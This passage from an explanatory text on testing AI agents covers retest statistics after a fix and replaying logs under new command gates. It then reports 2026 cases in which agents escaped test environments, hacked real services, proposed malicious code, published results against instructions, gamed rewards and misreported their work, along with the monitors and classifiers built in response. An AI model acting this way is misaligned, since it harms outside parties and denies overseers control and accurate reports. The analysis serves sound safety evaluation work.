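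The hidden cases have to differ in more than file names. Some should lead the agent to delete through Python, and others should use a network drive or a cloud folder instead of a link. After the developer has seen a hidden case fail and fixed the fault, the tester needs a new hidden set.

The tester adds the original case and its shrunk version to the permanent tests, and runs each at least 29 times. Hypothesis doesn't count such fixed inputs towards the number of examples, and the tester shouldn't either, because they aren't random draws from the generator. Hypothesis also lets programmers mark an input as expected to fail, to check that the test can still detect a violation. The tester could keep the unrepaired agent for the same purpose.

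A fresh random sample can't replace these targeted tests. The agent failed once in 10,000 runs before the fix. At that rate, the unfixed agent would pass another 10,000 random examples 37% of the time. If it failed on 10% of the targeted variations, it would almost never pass 300 in a row. The fresh sample is for finding problems the fix causes elsewhere. For instance, the new filter might make the agent move files to a temporary folder that the system later empties.

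### How many new examples a fix needs

If the tester treats the repaired agent as new, about 10,000 examples without a failure give an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate at 95% confidence, as before. If the tester also counts the earlier failure, the same bound requires about 15,800 examples in all, with no further failures.

Littlewood and Wright studied this choice for the reactor software described earlier. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so a failure during the test meant a repair and another test. One proposal was to require the same number of clean examples each time, about 4,600. This gives no credit for examples that passed before the failure, but it also doesn't count the failure against the software. Software that keeps taking the same test will eventually pass by luck, even if no repair improves it.

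Their first rule instead keeps a running total, so examples run before a repair still count. For 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the software needs 4,602 examples with no failures, 6,635 with one or 8,402 with two. If it fails on example 1,000, it needs another 5,635 examples without a failure after the repair, more than the original 4,602. If it fails on example 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more.

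The same thing can happen with the tidying agent. If the tester ran all 10,000 examples and found one failure, they need only 5,800 more to reach 15,800. Counting the failure makes the second test shorter than ignoring it would, because the 9,999 passes count too.

Littlewood and Wright prefer a second rule, based on the probability that the system will get through a given number of future runs without failing. In their Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, 10,000 clean examples give the agent a 95% chance of passing the next 526. After one failure, the agent needs about 20,250 examples in all to get back to that 95% chance. Even if it failed on example 10,000, the next test would need about 10,250 examples, slightly more than the first.

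| Failures so far | Total examples for a failure rate below 0.03% | Total for a 95% chance that the next 526 runs are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 15,800 | 20,250 |
| 2 | 21,000 | 30,500 |
| 3 | 25,850 | 40,750 |

A Bayesian tester may move down the table as failures occur. Under classical statistics, moving down a row after a failure raises the chance of wrongly passing the agent above 5%. In the earlier example, it reached 7.6%.

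Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair is good, but Littlewood and Wright defend it because the removed fault may have caused only a tiny share of all failures. They admit that the assumption is too optimistic if the repair adds a worse fault, and they leave that problem unsolved. For a high-stakes property, running at least 10,000 fresh examples on the repaired agent is therefore safer, even when the running total requires only 5,800.

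### Which old results still count

Whether old runs say anything about the repaired agent depends on the repair. Zhao and colleagues work this out for agents with a *gate*, a program that can block the agent's commands. They take the recorded runs and calculate what a new gate would have done at each step. A run then falls into one of three groups:

- The new gate never acts differently from the old one. The recorded result still holds.
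- The new gate stops the run. Harm that came before the stop remains, and the owner decides how to count the unfinished task.
- The new gate refuses a command and lets the agent try something else. The log can't show what the agent would do next, so the tester has to restore the saved state and run the agent from there.

In their main experiment, the researchers had 7,200 recorded runs of an agent and wanted to predict how often it would break the rules under two new gates. Both gates let the agent try again after a refusal.

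| | Rate of harm according to the log alone | With reruns from saved states | In live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if harm was at most 25% and the agent still completed enough tasks. The log alone wasn't enough to decide either case. Using the reruns, they approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, and the live runs led to the same decisions. Once they had the log, the reruns needed half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to decide both cases.

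The log has to show when harm occurred. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a gate would have stopped the agent before or after it deleted something. In one set of 300 runs, the researchers could guarantee a harm rate of at most 6.4% with the timing, but only at most 15.9% without it.

For the photo case, the tester could run the new filter over all 10,000 recordings. If it would have acted in only 40 of them, the other 9,960 results still hold, and a few hundred reruns from saved states would cover the 40. This takes little compute and can show whether the filter blocks deletions that users want.

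It can't show that the fix works, because the developer wrote the filter after seeing the one failure in those recordings. A filter that blocked only `rm Downloads/Holiday/*` would also remove the only failure from the old test. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also measured rates above 10%, with an allowed error of 1.5 percentage points, which is 50 times the 0.03% that matters here.

Old results are a much weaker guide after a change of model. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs, it reproduced none of 99 runs from start to finish, while the old model reproduced every one. A change to the prompt can have a similar effect, because the model reads the prompt before every decision. When the researchers only announced a gate in the agent's prompt, the gate stopped more runs than predicted from the old logs. In such cases the tester needs a new sample.

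The tester can leave the earlier failure out of the count if an experiment has confirmed the cause, the fix blocks that cause in general, and the repaired agent passes the hidden variations. The 9,999 passes also have to be left out, unless a replay shows that the repaired agent still passes those cases. The new sample has to be full-sized on its own. If the cause is unknown or the fix is only a line in the prompt, the failure should stay in the count.

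The record should show how many failures have been dropped, even if there were good reasons for dropping them. Suppose an agent has a failure rate of 0.03%, and after each failed test its developer makes a fix that has no effect and starts again from zero. Each test of 10,000 examples has a 5% chance of passing, so the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. A reader who sees only the last test can't tell this agent from one that passed the first time.

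## How developers and the law respond to failures found in testing

In 2026, AI agents misbehaved so seriously in several tests and in internal use that the organisations running them stopped an evaluation, a training run or a release. These cases show how much evidence it takes for a developer to stop work, and what the developer wants to see before starting again. None of them came from a strict property test, which has a generator, a fixed rule and a planned number of examples.

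### Stopping after one event

On 28 July 2026, a security alert at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began reviewing an AI agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project during a test of its hacking skills on a simulated network. AISI declared a security incident, disabled internal access to its most capable models and, within an hour of the alert, ended every run of the evaluation.

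AISI checked all 122 runs for similar incidents only afterwards. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's failure rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Starting each example on a fresh virtual machine doesn't prevent this if all the machines share the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it says it can't yet tell how likely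 such behaviour is in other conditions.

AISI's response didn't depend on any of these numbers, because AISI stopped the evaluation before counting anything. It doesn't mention setting a limit on unsanctioned actions for this test. It seems to have treated the agent as a security team would treat an intruder, where one confirmed case is enough to act. That was sensible given the stakes, but the first unsanctioned action took place on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

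A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI is adding live monitoring, finer control of network access and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which were simulations and attacked no real system.

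A single incident also led OpenAI to halt training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 20 September, an agent in training that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later, before the wider halt.

OpenAI paused training of its frontier AI models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and that some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and resumed training on 1 October, this time with internet access blocked.

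Searching for failures was a better choice here than waiting for them to occur at random, for the reasons Kaur gives. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so more difficult routes may still exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

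OpenAI had already paused some of its training once that summer, after its models left a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, along with four other services. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the pause had lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned runs were still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting its main safety document, so at least some of the rules for future incidents came after this one.

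### Stopping after several incidents

Earlier in the year, OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff for a different reason. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and a few employees were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents. In one, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model also published them on GitHub, where anyone could read them. In the other, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

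OpenAI paused access because of "incidents like these". It doesn't say how many incidents or runs there were or who made the decision, and it doesn't mention a threshold. It had already arranged a way to stop. Few people had access, somebody was watching, and the company could withdraw the model.

A violation can be irreversible even if nothing breaks. For example, OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but others working on the same public challenge had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

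Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the session as a whole rather than each action separately. If the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to get around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This is the right kind of test for a fix, but the strength of the evidence is hard to judge without the number of actions. For example, if the replay contained 30 serious actions and the monitor caught them all, it could still miss up to about 10% of such actions. The designers also already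 knew these situations, so the replay didn't test the safeguards on hidden cases.

In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out and did nothing, but a tester who counts attempts, as the tidying agent's tester might count blocked deletions, would probably rate that case higher. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first weeks after it restored access, but without the number of sessions, a reader can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

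Anthropic's pause also followed several incidents, some of them at other organisations. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The outside company that ran those evaluations had left internet access open by mistake. AISI published its report about Mythos 5 five days later.

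Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains what it stopped and what it changed before resuming:

- It paused outside evaluations of unreleased models' hacking skills, and resumed them once it had a set of practices for the evaluators. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the evaluator verifies this every time. The prompt states what is off limits, the evaluator confirms that the task is solvable, and a monitor ends any run that goes out of scope.
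- It briefly paused its own evaluations of the same kind. They resumed with a classifier, a program that recognises attempts to escape the test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.
- It paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or an improved classifier.

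These conditions concern the safeguards around the models. Anthropic does not claim to have removed the models' tendency to behave this way, and it was still investigating the causes when the evaluations resumed.

Anthropic suspected that models learn recklessness from training tasks that reward cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks where cheating was possible. In simulations modelled partly on the summer's incidents, that model attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to other companies. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that it caused these incidents, and Anthropic doesn't believe it was the only cause.

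Anthropic had also acted on two earlier problems that didn't involve a break-in. In February it noticed that a model was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the problem appeared. In April it froze its training environments for about a month because faulty ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and restored each one only after someone had fixed it.

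Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and the faulty environment stayed in use longer than it should have. This is the danger of alarm fatigue described earlier. In response, Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss and working with the people who build the environments to make the warnings more precise.

### Withholding a release because of its scores

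OpenAI based its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, on a comparison of test results. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the article doesn't identify. The model sometimes described its own actions inaccurately and sometimes went beyond its task without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two respects.

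The phrase suggests that OpenAI had a standard in mind, but the press accounts give neither a required score nor the number of runs. Without those numbers, an outsider can't tell how large the decline was or whether it could have been chance. The formula in Bhardwaj's AgentAssay requires about 215 runs of each version to reliably detect a drop from 90% to 80%.

According to Mint, Jain also said that the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The long-running model had presented the same trade-off, since it kept looking for a way to finish where earlier models had stopped.

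OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

Inaccurate reports to the user helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, yet GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale with a similar weakness. It may have been much smaller, or OpenAI may have decided that other improvements made up for it. A published limit, such as the highest acceptable share of misleading reports, would let readers tell these explanations apart. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

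### What companies decide in advance

The large developers have published frameworks that set out in advance how they will decide on a release, but these mostly concern catastrophes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harms, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do. In the highest tier for hacking, for instance, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Test scores set in advance indicate when a model may have reached a new tier. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier because it couldn't rule that out. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

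Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also relies on capabilities. It defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. As part of its approach, Anthropic publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with goals for improving its security, its safeguards, its models' alignment, and public policy.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a property test checks what an agent does. Any agent with command-line access can delete a folder of photos, so no capability test will show whether it respects the limits its user set. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control come closest to covering this, because they consider deception and unauthorised action, but the company calls most of them exploratory. An owner who wants a rule about deleted files therefore has to write it.

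The clearest triggers developers have written apply to single runs. Under Anthropic's practices for evaluators, one violation of the stated scope ends the run. OpenAI's monitor pauses a session even when a problem is only suspected. These rules can be strict because little is lost when a run is stopped. If a monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of good runs, a test of 10,000 loses about ten, whereas a false alarm that cancels a release could waste months of work. The tester has to keep stopped runs in the count, as with crashed runs.

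According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model must now also go through a "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff can use it. This check might not have stopped the long-running model even if it had existed then, because OpenAI's evaluations at the time didn't capture the kinds of failure that model showed.

For failures that appear later, OpenAI's framework refers to a written incident plan. Staff first decide whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is, then look for the cause and contain the damage. They also check whether the law requires a report.

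### When the law requires a report

Developers usually don't have to report a violation as an incident if it occurs only in a test and harms nobody outside it. Exceptions depend on what the test was for and what the agent did.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, known as SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Someone who rents such a model to tidy folders has no duties under it. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

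1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

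The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth doesn't, but the law requires no incident report when a model deceives its overseers in a test designed to elicit that deception. If the model deceives the developer during ordinary work, or in a test of something else, the developer may have to report it.

GPT-6.1 Astra's poor scores therefore seem to fall outside the definition to the extent that they came from tests for deception. OpenAI's long-running model comes closer to meeting it, because the model got around the company's own controls in internal use. But the definition also requires that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and publishing a method on GitHub hardly shows that. In AISI's evaluation, the agent deceived members of the public rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt, so on a plain reading the definition doesn't cover that case either.

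New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, so it probably treats failures found in testing similarly, but its reporting deadline is shorter.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds reporting deadlines and covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

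| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

The European definition has no exemption for tests, but it requires a harmful result. A developer has nothing to report if the tidying agent deletes invented photos on a virtual machine, but could have to report an agent that breaks into a real company's computers during an evaluation, if the breach is serious enough.

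Authorities can also learn about test results from reports that developers submit. Companies that sign the EU code send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, including its evaluations. In California, large developers regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers can also disclose more than they have to. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and AISI told GitHub and other affected parties about its agents before or soon after publishing.

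The table lists the main cases in order of the response.

| Case (2026) | What the organisation found | What it stopped | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, before July | Several incidents in internal use; no count given | Internal access | New tests, training and monitoring, then a replay of earlier failures; limited access restored |
| AISI's evaluation, July | One malicious code proposal, then 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | All runs of the evaluation, and internal access to the most capable models | Work on live monitoring, network controls and checks of each task |
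| Anthropic's evaluations and training, July and August | Three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, and AISI's findings on Mythos 5 | Outside and internal hacking evaluations, and higher-risk training | A classifier that ends runs and new practices for evaluators; evaluations and most training resumed |
| OpenAI's training run, September | One agent that reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Escape tests, repairs and no internet access; training resumed after 11 days |
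| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worse results than its predecessor in two safety evaluations; no run count reported | The October release | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
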